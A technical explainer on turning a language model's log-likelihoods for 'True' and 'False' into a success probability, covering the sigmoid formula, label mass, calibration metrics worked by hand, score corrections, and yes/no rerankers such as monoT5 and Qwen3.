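# Eliciting a success probability from a language model by comparing the log-likelihoods of "True" and "False"

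## Token probabilities and what it means for them to be calibrated

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every possible next piece, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots use these probabilities to write, but a user can also use them to estimate the chance that a claim is true. The user puts the claim in a prompt, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" instead of letting the model write a reply. Simple arithmetic combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. Researchers have used such numbers to rank search results and to judge whether a robot arm has finished its task. But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the number matches how often such claims are true. Claims that score 0.8 might be true eight times in ten or five times in ten.

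### From text to log-likelihoods

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text: often whole words, sometimes parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the size of a typical vocabulary at 50 to 200 thousand tokens. Take the prompt "Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or False? Answer:". One run of the model over this text yields a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit *z* and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

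p(token) = exp(z_token) / Σ exp(z_v), summed over every token v

Suppose "True" has a logit of 5, "False" 3 and "Yes" 2, and the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 24.1. The exponentials of the first three are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4. Dividing each by the total, 200, gives probabilities of 0.742 for "True", 0.100 for "False" and 0.037 for "Yes", which leaves 0.121 for the rest of the vocabulary. The log-likelihood of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, here −0.298 for "True" and −2.298 for "False". The success probability is "True"'s share of the two labels' combined probability, 0.742 / 0.842, or about 0.88.

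The log-likelihood of a string of several tokens is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used testing library does this in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They point out that a plain sum tends to favour the shortest answer, which is a good reason to prefer single-token labels.

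When a chatbot writes, software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can differ. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the log-likelihoods used for scoring stay fixed, apart from small numerical differences.

### Base models, feedback training and examples in the prompt

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the training penalty is the negative log-likelihood of the token that came next. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between a hundred contexts, of which 70 continue with "True" and 30 with "False". If it gives "True" probability q, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. This gives some reason to hope that a base model's probabilities will be calibrated. But they would be calibrated to the frequencies of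 words in text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) stress in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that token probabilities represent uncertainty about how a text continues, which is not the same as uncertainty about the claim.

Base models are also poorly suited to conversation. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Further training usually starts with instruction tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on examples of questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which often follows, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences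 as a numerical reward, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs with a higher reward. Newer methods add rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

Training for reward favours different probabilities than training for prediction. In the 70-to-30 case, if a correct label earns a reward of 1, a model that gives "True" probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 1. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the objective favours putting probability on the preferred answer over matching frequencies. In practice, developers add a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the starting model. Lambert shows that the optimum then multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β at 0.1, the odds on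 "True" rise from 7 to 3 to about 127 to 1, so a calibrated 0.7 becomes 0.992. This is a toy calculation, and how far real training shifts probabilities in this direction is an empirical question.

A prompt can also include solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, defined the terms few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot. A few-shot prompt contains as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. None of the three changes the model's parameters. The choice still matters for calibration, because solved True/False examples give the model labelled data, which a zero-shot prompt lacks. That data carries information about the task, including roughly how often "True" is the right label.

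### What the prompt asks about

The same True/False format can be used to ask about different things. One is a factual statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Another is a proposed answer to a question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, followed by a proposed answer and the options (A) True and (B) False. They then read the probabilities of the two options. The probability that the answer is true is called P(True). The format can also be used to ask about an event. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) give the model a video of a robot and a sentence claiming that the video shows the robot completing a certain task, then ask it to decide whether the sentence is true.

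Calibration depends on the set of cases as well as on the model. In one test, Kadavath and colleagues paired each question once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, so exactly half the proposed answers were true. In another, the model judged answers it had generated itself, so the share of true cases was the model's own accuracy. The wrong answers in that test were probably harder to spot, because the model had already given them a fair amount of probability. With robot videos, the share of true cases depends on how good the robot is. A score that matches the frequencies in one of these sets may well not match them in another.

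The word "verbalised" is also ambiguous. Lin and colleagues use "verbalized probability" for a confidence that the model writes out, such as "61%" or "medium confidence", and contrast it with the log-likelihood of "True" after the answer. Cook and Song (2026) use the word the same way in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, where one scale runs from "Not at all confident" (counted as 20%) to "Completely confident" (counted as 100%). But in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020), a "verbalizer" is the function that assigns a word such as "Yes" or "No" to each class, and the classifier then compares how likely those words are. "Stated confidence" is a clearer name for what the model writes, and "label score" for what is computed from the likelihoods of the label words. The two can differ for the same claim, as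 when a model has a label score of 0.88 but writes "95%".

Stated confidence works with any chatbot, but label scores need log-likelihoods, which Biderman and colleagues complain that many commercial interfaces do not expose. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing repeated replies and counting how often "True" came back, though this gives a much coarser number.

### Calibration and discrimination, worked by hand

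A score is calibrated if, among all the cases with score q, a fraction q turn out true. Calibration is therefore a property of many predictions together, and a single prediction can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. For a yes/no outcome Y, *TCE* (2023) writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | score = q) = q, for every q. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the common example of weather forecasts, where it should rain on about 70% of all the days with a 70% forecast of rain.

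Discrimination is how well a score ranks true claims above false ones, regardless of the score's absolute values. A made-up example with ten claims, half of them true, shows how a score can do well on either discrimination or calibration and badly on the other.

| Claim | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | true | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 3 | true | 0.75 | 0.97 |
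| 4 | false | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 5 | true | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 6 | false | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 7 | true | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 8 | false | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 9 | false | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 10 | false | 0.05 | 0.90 |

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), we sort predictions into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of true cases in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. With five bins of width 0.2, two claims fall in each bin under score A. The top bin has an average score of 0.9 and both claims are true, so the gap is 0.1. The next bin has an average score of 0.7 and one of its two claims is true, so the gap is 0.2. The gaps in the remaining three bins, in descending order of score, are 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Each bin holds a fifth of the cases, so the ECE is 0.6/5 = 0.12.

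The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. For score A, claim 1 contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 and claim 4 contributes 0.65² = 0.4225. The ten terms add up to 1.425, so the Brier score is 0.1425.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one. Five true and five false claims make 25 pairs of one true and one false claim. Under score A, claims 1, 2 and 3 each rank above all five false claims, claim 5 ranks above four of them and claim 7 ranks above three, so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

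Score B ranks every true claim above every false one, so its AUROC is 1. The lowest score for a true claim is 0.95, and the highest for a false claim is 0.94. But all ten scores lie between 0.90 and 0.99, while only half the claims are true. All ten fall into the top bin, where the average score is 0.945 and the share of true claims is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.445. The third method in the comparison gives every claim a score of 0.5.

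| Method | ECE (five bins of width 0.2) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.12 | 0.143 | 0.88 |
| Score B | 0.445 | 0.424 | 1.00 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The constant method has a perfect ECE but cannot distinguish between claims, a weakness of ECE that Tian and colleagues point out. Score B is excellent as a ranking but useless as a probability. Someone who knew the outcomes could fix it by moving scores above 0.945 towards 1 and scores below 0.945 towards 0, but a zero-shot user doesn't have the labelled cases this requires.

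P(True) scores can get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones without becoming better calibrated. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge their own answers in six languages. When the answer was in the same language as the question or as the instruction to judge it, AUROC rose on two of three benchmarks, but calibration did not improve on either of them.

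The Brier score reflects both properties, so it is a sensible single measure, but it should be compared with a baseline. If a share b of the cases is true, assigning every case a probability of b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for an even split and only 0.0475 when 5% of the cases are true. Kadavath and colleagues observed this with small models on hard mathematics and programming tasks. Nearly all of those models' answers were wrong, so a P(True) close to zero for every answer was enough to give a very good Brier score.

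### Why ECE figures from different papers do not line up

The same predictions can have a different ECE depending on how they are binned. With two bins instead of five, score A has an ECE of 0.05, because errors in opposite directions cancel within each bin. With ten bins, each claim is alone in its bin, so the share of true cases there can only be 0 or 1, and the ECE rises to 0.31. Large samples reduce this effect but do not remove it.

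Papers divide predictions into bins differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) uses ten bins of equal width, and Yeom and colleagues use fifteen. Equal widths are questionable for recent models, whose scores tend to cluster near the top of the range. As Pavlovic explains, a few bins then carry nearly all the weight. For score B, five equally filled bins give 0.465 instead of 0.445. This difference is small, but it could be larger in other cases.

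ECE also depends on which options are counted and whether the gaps are squared, choices that are easier to overlook. On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues count only the option with the highest probability, and they note that this makes the ECE larger. On a True/False question, the same rule turns a score of 0.05 for "True" into a confidence of 0.95 in "False". With bins of width 0.2, this raises the ECE of score A from 0.12 to 0.21. Tian and colleagues define ECE with squared gaps, and the squares of score A's original five gaps average 0.02. The Brier score and AUROC don't use bins and are safer to compare across papers, provided the cases are similar.

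## From two log-likelihoods to one probability

Turning the scores for "True" and "False" into one number takes a single run of the model and a few lines of arithmetic. Take the statement "The Danube flows through ten countries", and suppose that a model gives "True" a log-likelihood of −0.92 and "False" one of −2.02. These figures are invented, and they will serve as the example from here on. In pseudocode:

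```
prompt  = statement + " True or False? Answer:"
logp    = next_token_log_likelihoods(model, prompt)

l_true  = logp[" True"]                # -0.92
l_false = logp[" False"]               # -2.02
d       = l_true - l_false             #  1.10
score   = 1 / (1 + exp(-d))            #  0.75
mass    = exp(l_true) + exp(l_false)   #  0.53
```

The prompt must end exactly where the label should begin. In many models the space before a word is part of the word's token, so the natural continuation after "Answer:" is " True" with a leading space. If the prompt ends in a space, that token no longer fits, and the model has to continue in a way that was rare in its training text. Biderman and colleagues warn that even whitespace in a prompt can change benchmark results significantly. With a chatbot, the prompt must also include the marker that opens the model's reply, or the next token may continue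 the user's question.

### The sigmoid and the cancelled denominator

The score is the share of the two labels' combined probability that falls on "True". Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by p(True) gives

p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)) = 1 / (1 + p(False)/p(True)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the log-likelihood of "True" minus that of "False". The last step works because the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logarithms. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is called the sigmoid, and it turns any real number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity d is the True-False log-odds, so exp(d) is the odds on "True". In the example exp(1.1) is 3.0, and odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75.

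Raw logits give the same result. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit z by a sum S over the whole vocabulary, so a token's log-likelihood is z − ln S. Both labels compete for the same position and share the same S, which therefore cancels:

d = (z_True − ln S) − (z_False − ln S) = z_True − z_False

In the Canberra example, the logits were 5 and 3, and the log-likelihoods were −0.298 and −2.298. Both pairs differ by 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, which matches the result of dividing the probabilities directly.

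Anyone who wants to rank cases should keep d as well as the score. Adding 1 to d always multiplies the odds by 2.72, but it hardly changes the score when the score is near 0 or 1. For example, a d of 6 gives a score of 0.998 and a d of 9 gives 0.9999, and both round to 1.00 at two decimals.

### What the normalisation discards

The two-way normalised probability is the conditional probability that the next token is "True", given that it is either "True" or "False". If software drew the next token 1,000 times in the Danube example, it would get "True" roughly 400 times, "False" 130 times and something else 470 times. Excluding those 470, about three quarters of the draws are "True".

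This calculation does not account for how often such statements are true, so 0.75 is a success probability only if the score proves to be calibrated.

The score also doesn't show the label mass, p(True) + p(False), which is the total probability the model gives the two labels. Here it is 0.53. Subtracting 4.6 from both log-likelihoods would leave d at 1.1 and the score at 0.75, but the label mass would fall to 0.005. The score would then describe only the roughly 1 in 190 draws in which the model produced either label.

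Label mass limits how far the discarded tokens could have moved the score. In the Danube example, the probability of an affirmative answer would be 0.40 if every other token were a way of denying the statement, and 0.87 if every other token were a way of affirming it. The width of this range is always one minus the label mass, so at a label mass of 0.99 the normalisation changes almost nothing. The label mass is worth recording next to the score, since it requires no extra model calls.

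Some software omits the normalisation. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true*, part of a library for measuring the uncertainty of language models, returns minus the log-likelihood of "True" and ignores "False". This gives the Danube statement an uncertainty of 0.92. A statement with 0.40 on "True" and 0.59 on "False" would get the same value, even though "False" is the more likely label. p(True) alone would rank cases just as well as the normalised probability if the label mass were the same in every case. When the label mass varies, p(True) reflects both the relative probability of the two labels and their combined probability. For the document ranker monoT5, discussed in the next section, the ranking fails without normalisation.

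### Whether to call it the model's confidence

Researchers often describe this number as the model's confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether that is justified. They take confidence to mean a credence, a mental state that represents a degree of belief and helps to explain behaviour, as it does in people. They think researchers mostly mean this literally. Many researchers also say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which only makes sense if the models have some, so it is harder to read them as merely extracting useful numbers that happen to be calibrated.

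Keeling and Street argue for the two-way formula in steps, using the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The simplest proposal is to equate the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", but "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" would affirm the claim just as well. Summing the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens fixes that, but the affirmative and negative totals still don't add up to 1, because irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" always get a little probability. Keeling and Street therefore divide the affirmative total by the combined total for affirmations and denials, on the grounds that only tokens expressing an attitude to the claim are evidence of a credence. This gives the two-way formula with synonyms included.

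Some evidence also suggests that models have internal states a little like beliefs. Researchers have trained small networks to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether a statement is true, and these networks do better than chance. Keeling and Street consider this inconclusive, because the information about truth in the activations need not take the form of a degree of belief.

They then reject the normalised formula. "Probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim, so the argument for counting "Yes" and "No" applies to them as well. But it is unclear how to combine, for example, 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably" into a single number. They also object that the probabilities depend on wording. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, yet a model can give different probabilities after each,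 and there is no obvious reason to treat one of them as the true measure. Overall, they think it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and that label probabilities may fail to measure them even if they exist.

The objection about "probably" matters less when the label mass is high. At 0.99, hardly any probability is left for hedged answers, while at 0.53 there could be a lot. The objection about wording applies at any label mass. Still, a user who wants a success probability doesn't have to settle whether the model has credences. A weather simulation has no beliefs, yet anyone with rainfall records can check whether its forecasts are calibrated. But because the probability depends on wording, a calibration result holds for a particular prompt as well as a particular model, so a reworded prompt needs a new check.

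### Correcting the score with a temperature and an offset

Suppose labelled cases show that the scores are too extreme, or that they lean towards one label. A simple correction handles both:

corrected score = sigmoid(d/T + b)

The temperature T is a positive number, and values above 1 pull every score towards 0.5. The offset b shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. In the Danube example, a temperature of 2.5 alone turns 1.1 into 0.44 and the score into 0.61. An offset of −0.8 alone turns 1.1 into 0.3 and the score into 0.57. Together they give −0.36 and a score of 0.41. Written as a·d + b, with a = 1/T, this correction is known as Platt scaling, after John Platt. People usually choose the two numbers by minimising the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, over a set of labelled cases. Without labelled cases, one can still estimate an offset from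 an empty input, as the section on GPT-3 explains.

Temperature and offset correct different errors. Dividing d by a positive temperature can't change its sign, so temperature never moves a score across 0.5. Score B was 0.90 or higher for all ten claims in the table, so it needs a negative offset to bring any score below 0.5. Neither correction changes the order of the cases, so AUROC stays the same.

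An offset can also account for a change in how common true cases are. Adding −0.8 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.45, which takes 3 to 1 down to 1.35 to 1. This is the right adjustment when a score was calibrated on a set with 50% true cases and the new set has 31%, provided that the distribution of scores among true cases, and among false cases, hasn't changed. That assumption will often be wrong, for example if the new false cases are harder to spot.

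Temperature is also a setting for generating text, and it can distort the score. Keeling and Street explain that the setting divides every logit by T before the softmax, so a low value concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The shared denominator still cancels, and d becomes d/T. If an interface applies the setting before it reports log-likelihoods, a temperature of 0.5 doubles d to 2.2 and raises the score from 0.75 to 0.90. Keeling and Street suggest that if any value is non-arbitrary, it is the one used in training, typically 1. That is also the sensible value for reading label scores.

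### Spellings, letters and longer labels

The vocabulary usually contains several spellings of each label, such as "True" and "true", each with and without a leading space. One can add up the probabilities of all the spellings of a label or use only the most likely spelling, as Yeom and colleagues do. They take the largest logit among four spellings of "True", subtract the largest among four spellings of "False", and apply the sigmoid.

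The choice between adding the spellings and taking the largest logit can change the score. Suppose that in the Danube example lower-case "true" has probability 0.05 and lower-case "false" 0.12. Adding the spellings gives 0.45 for true and 0.25 for false, and so a score of 0.64. The largest-logit method still gives 0.75. The two methods agree if each label's probability is divided among its spellings in the same proportions. With four spellings per label, their log-odds can differ by at most ln 4, or 1.39, which could lower the example's score from 0.75 to 0.43. Adding seems the better default, since the spellings are mutually exclusive ways of giving the same answer. The same applies to synonyms such as "correct", and leaving them out makes results noticeably worse on some of the text-labelling tasks in a later section.

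One can score letters instead of the words, as Kadavath and colleagues did with the options (A) True and (B) False. Letters are nearly always single tokens, but they tie each label to a position in the prompt. If a model favours "A" or whichever option comes first, that bias will look like a belief that the statement is true. Running the prompt twice with the options swapped and averaging the two values of d removes a constant bias. For example, if d is 1.1 with "True" listed first and 0.3 with "True" listed second, the average is 0.7, which gives a score of 0.67.

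Some models also do badly when answers are scored by letter. Biderman and colleagues tested several on ARC, a set of school science questions, using one prompt style that scores the text of each answer and another that lists the answers and scores their letters. Mistral-7B got 50.1% right with the answer text and 72.4% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. True/False prompts may behave differently, but it seems unwise to assume that the formats are interchangeable. Scoring the label that the prompt asks for also matters. LM-Polygraph lists "(A) True" and "(B) False" in its prompt but scores the word "True", so it misses any probability on a reply that starts with the letter or the bracket.

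"True" and "False" are single tokens in all ten models that Yeom and colleagues studied, but their translations often are not. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one of the two words takes several tokens in at least eight of the ten models. Yeom and colleagues therefore kept the English labels even when the instructions were in another language. With longer labels, comparing raw logits no longer works, because each position has its own denominator and the denominators cancel only if the labels differ in a single token at the same position.

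EleutherAI, the research group behind the testing library that Biderman and colleagues describe, lists several ways to offset the plain sum's bias towards short labels. Two of them divide the sum by the label's length, in tokens or in bytes (for English text, a byte is one character). This can help when the aim is only to pick the best answer, but the plain sum is the right choice for a probability, because dividing by length distorts the odds. If both labels have two tokens, dividing by the number of tokens halves d, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2 and lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.63. The distortion is worse if the lengths differ. "True" has four bytes and "False" has five, so dividing by bytes turns −0.92 and −2.02 into −0.230 and −0.404. The difference is only 0.174, and the score drops to 0.54. Two labels of different lengths with equal log-likelihoods wouldn't score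 0.5, because the division favours the longer one.

EleutherAI also describes subtracting the log-likelihood that each label has without the prompt. With two labels, this adds an offset b to the difference between the log-likelihoods. If "True" is twice as likely as "False" without the prompt, b is −0.69 and the score in the example falls to 0.60. The developers of GPT-3 used this method on three benchmarks, and EleutherAI notes that the only reason they gave for choosing those three was that the method improved performance.

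A long label can be scored with less computation by using only the logits at the first position. *Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared this shortcut with letting the model write out its answer, using the logit of the label's first token, the logit of its last token, or the average or sum over all its tokens. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, the base model Mistral v0.3 got 21.6% right by writing and 48.4% with the first-token shortcut. The instruction-tuned version did better by writing, with 65.1% right compared with 46.8% for the shortcut. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because those for written answers also showed letters for the options. The shortcut has a basic flaw when it uses later tokens, because a logit at the first position measures how well a token would start the reply, which is weak evidence of how likely that token is to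 come second or third.

### Labels that are missing or come late

Many interfaces return only the most likely tokens at each position, for example the top 20, and may leave out one of the labels. The missing label's probability is then unknown, but it can't be higher than that of the least likely token listed. If "True" has a probability of 0.40, "False" is missing and the least likely token listed has 0.001, the two-way score must be above 0.99.

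Other ways of filling in a missing label's probability can give a very different score. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) use p(True) if "False" is missing and 1 − p(False) if "True" is missing. If "True" has 0.40 and "False" is missing, this rule gives 0.40, but the two-way score is above 0.99. If "False" has 0.13 and "True" is missing, it gives 0.87, but the two-way score is below 0.01. Smith and Ferrie apply the rule where the model has written one of the labels, so that label will usually have most of the probability and the error will be small. Where the label mass is low, the bound from the last listed token is much safer.

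Sometimes the reply starts with neither label, because some models put formatting before their answer and reasoning models reason first. Smith and Ferrie's November 2026 study shows how this affects different ways of reading P(True). Several vision-language models, or several runs of one model, answered a question about an image. Each then judged whether its own answer was correct, with the instruction to reply with exactly "True" or "False", and software kept the answer with the highest score. The study measured the quality of the kept answers, so its results are evidence about ranking, not calibration.

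The table shows average performance over 16 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three combinations of two openly available models, GLM 4.6V Flash and Qwen 3.5 9B. The "last label" rows use the position of the last "True" or "False" in the reply.

| Reading of P(True) | GLM and Qwen | Qwen, three runs | Qwen with reasoning, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, counted as 1 or 0 | 65.2 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
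| First token, p(True) alone | 78.5 | 80.3 | 77.1 |
| First token, normalised | 65.9 | 80.3 | 77.2 |
| Last label, p(True) alone | 69.0 | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Last label, normalised | 69.3 | 80.4 | 79.1 |
| Random choice of answer | 70.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Best single model or run | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.7 |

In the GLM and Qwen column, the first-token reading scores almost 13 points higher without normalisation, but only by accident, as Smith and Ferrie explain. GLM almost always starts its verdict with a formatting marker, so "True" has almost no probability at the first position. On one question that GLM got wrong, "True" had 2.6% there and 98.9% at the position where GLM wrote it. Reading p(True) at the first token therefore rejects nearly all of GLM's answers and keeps Qwen's, which are better on average. The result, 78.5, is no improvement on the best single model. Normalising removes this bias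 against GLM's answers, because two tiny probabilities can still have a large ratio. If "True" had 0.4% and "False" 0.01%, the normalised score would be 0.98.

Even when the scores are read at the last label, which is the right token, choosing between GLM and Qwen scores about 69, slightly below a random choice, because GLM is overconfident about its own answers. GLM got three of the six questions that Smith and Ferrie show in detail wrong, and at the position of the label it gave "True" 98.9%, 81.7% and 98.9% on those three. Qwen's scores were often lower even when its answers were right, so GLM's wrong answers were chosen. Choosing between different models requires their scores to be on the same scale, and no way of reading the labels guarantees that.

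With three runs of the same Qwen model, the problem of scale disappears. All four token-based readings score between 80.2 and 80.4, less than two points above a random choice. When Qwen reasons before its verdict, the first token is the start of the reasoning, and the first-token readings do no better than a random choice, while the last-label readings do about two points better. The gap between the two kinds of reading is largest when GLM is paired with the reasoning version of Qwen. There, the first-token reading scores 62.9, a random choice 69.4 and the last-label reading 77.3.

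Smith and Ferrie conclude that normalisation is detrimental for P(True) across their models and benchmarks, but the GLM results make this weak evidence against normalising. Normalising changed the averages in the table by at most 0.3 points when the label was at the position being read. The large difference came from a position where neither label belonged, which would have shown up as a label mass close to zero. Someone who controls the whole prompt can often fix this by adding the model's usual formatting marker to the end of the prompt, so that the label comes next.

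## monoT5 and ShieldGemma: classifiers trained to answer with one word

Training a model to reply with one of two words removes most of the reading problems described so far. After many thousands of examples that end in "true" or "false", nearly all the probability should fall on those two tokens, in a single known spelling. However, evidence from document rankers and safety filters suggests that the scores are often not calibrated, even though the model was trained on labelled cases, which a zero-shot user lacks.

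### Ranking documents with monoT5

Many search systems collect candidate documents with a fast keyword method such as BM25, then reorder them with a slower model called a reranker. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Nogueira, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced monoT5, a reranker built from Google's text-to-text model T5. The input contains a query, a document and the word "Relevant:", and the model learns to write "true" or "false" next. The document's score is the probability of "true" under a softmax over those two words' logits alone, which equals the sigmoid of the "true" logit minus the "false" logit.

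The training data came from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages from Bing search results and about a million questions. It includes about 530,000 pairs of a question and a relevant passage, plus non-relevant passages. For each test question, BM25 supplied 1,000 candidates for the model to reorder. The measure, MRR@10, gives a question 1 point if the first relevant passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10, then averages over questions. On about 6,900 development questions, the results were:

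| Method | Parameters | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | – | 0.184 |
| BM25, then BERT-large | 340 million | 0.372 |
| BM25, then monoT5 base | 220 million | 0.381 |
| BM25, then monoT5 large | 770 million | 0.393 |
| BM25, then monoT5 3B | 3 billion | 0.398 |

BERT-large, an older kind of model, classifies through a newly added output layer instead of label words. The largest monoT5 also did well on collections it had not been trained on. On Robust04, a collection with 249 search topics, it raised nDCG@20, a measure that rewards relevant documents near the top, from 0.424 to 0.609. PARADE, a BERT-based system trained on Robust04, scored 0.571.

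All these measures depend only on the order of the documents. The scores are unlikely to be usable as probabilities, because half the examples in each training batch were relevant, while a typical question has about one relevant passage among its 1,000 candidates. If the scores are perfectly calibrated on the balanced batches, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Provided that the scores within each class keep the same distribution, going from an even split to 1 in 1,000 divides those odds by 999, which lowers the probability to 0.09 without changing the ranking.

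### Why the "true" logit alone fails

Nogueira and colleagues tried three ways of scoring with the smallest model. The two-way softmax gave an MRR@10 of 0.381, the probability of "true" over the full vocabulary gave 0.379, and the raw logit of "true" gave 0.026. The first version of the paper, by Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), had reported scores close to zero for both the full-vocabulary probability and the raw logit, but in the published version only the raw logit scores that low.

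Ranking documents by the raw "true" logit fails because the overall level of the logits can drift from one document to the next. Training doesn't fix this level, since the loss depends only on probabilities, which stay the same if every logit rises by the same amount. Suppose document A has logits of 5 for "true" and 3 for "false", and document B has 8 and 10. Ranking by the "true" logit puts B first, although B's logit for "false" is higher than its logit for "true". A softmax over the two logits gives "true" a probability of 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, which puts A first.

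The full softmax removes this drift, but p(true) still depends on the label mass. If document A has 0.30 on "true" and 0.10 on "false", and B has 0.45 and 0.50, p(true) alone ranks B first. The two-way scores are 0.75 and 0.47, so A ranks first. B led only because of its higher label mass, which might just reflect cleaner formatting. This hardly matters for monoT5, presumably because training pushed the label mass close to 1 for every document.

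The label mass could vary more in zero-shot ranking, but the one comparison available suggests that the damage to the ranking can be small. In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) had a Google model label documents "Not Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" or "Highly Relevant" without training it for the task. Ranking by the log-likelihood of "Highly Relevant" alone gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.501 over eight collections, against 0.499 for a score that used all three normalised probabilities. Zhuang and colleagues contrast this with monoT5 and suggest that one label is enough for larger models. But a log-likelihood is already normalised over the whole vocabulary, and that worked for monoT5 too.

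### Which words to train on

Nogueira and colleagues also trained the smallest model with other pairs of words, including some that make no sense. The table gives MRR@10 by the number of relevant pairs in the training data. For 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, the figures are averages over five samples.

| Word for relevant / non-relevant | 1,000 | 10,000 | 530,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.374 |
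| yes / no | 0.218 | 0.301 | 0.378 |
| false / true | 0.243 | 0.282 | 0.374 |
| hot / cold | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.375 |
| apple / orange | 0.206 | 0.260 | 0.376 |
| hot / orange | 0.194 | 0.242 | 0.377 |
| word fragments "ab" / "de" | 0.179 | 0.228 | 0.377 |

With all the training data, the choice of words made no real difference, and a model trained to write "false" for relevant documents ranked them as well as one trained to write "true". With 10,000 pairs, every option except "yes" and "no" did significantly worse than "true" and "false". With 1,000, most of the differences were within the noise, though the word fragments did slightly worse than BM25 alone. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that T5 relies on what it learned about the words in pretraining when examples are scarce. Zero-shot use depends entirely on the words' existing meaning. After full training the words are arbitrary names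 for two outputs, so a good result from a trained classifier is little evidence that the same words would work without training.

### Yes/no rerankers since monoT5

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent rerankers that use this method, built by Alibaba's Qwen team with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt contains an instruction, a query and a document, and tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct word. The scoring formula printed in the paper raises *e* to the power of the two probabilities, which would keep every score between 0.27 and 0.73. Qwen's released code uses the logits instead, so it computes the usual two-way score. Its prompt ends with an empty reasoning block so that the label comes next.

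Another of Qwen's code examples outputs the log-odds d by default. For the query "What is the capital of China?", a sentence naming Beijing gets 5.06 and a passage about gravity gets −14.25. The sigmoid turns these into 0.994 and 0.0000006. Similarly, utahnlp's *tevatron3-reranker-8b-distill*, built on a Qwen model, uses the logit of " yes" minus that of " no", each with a leading space.

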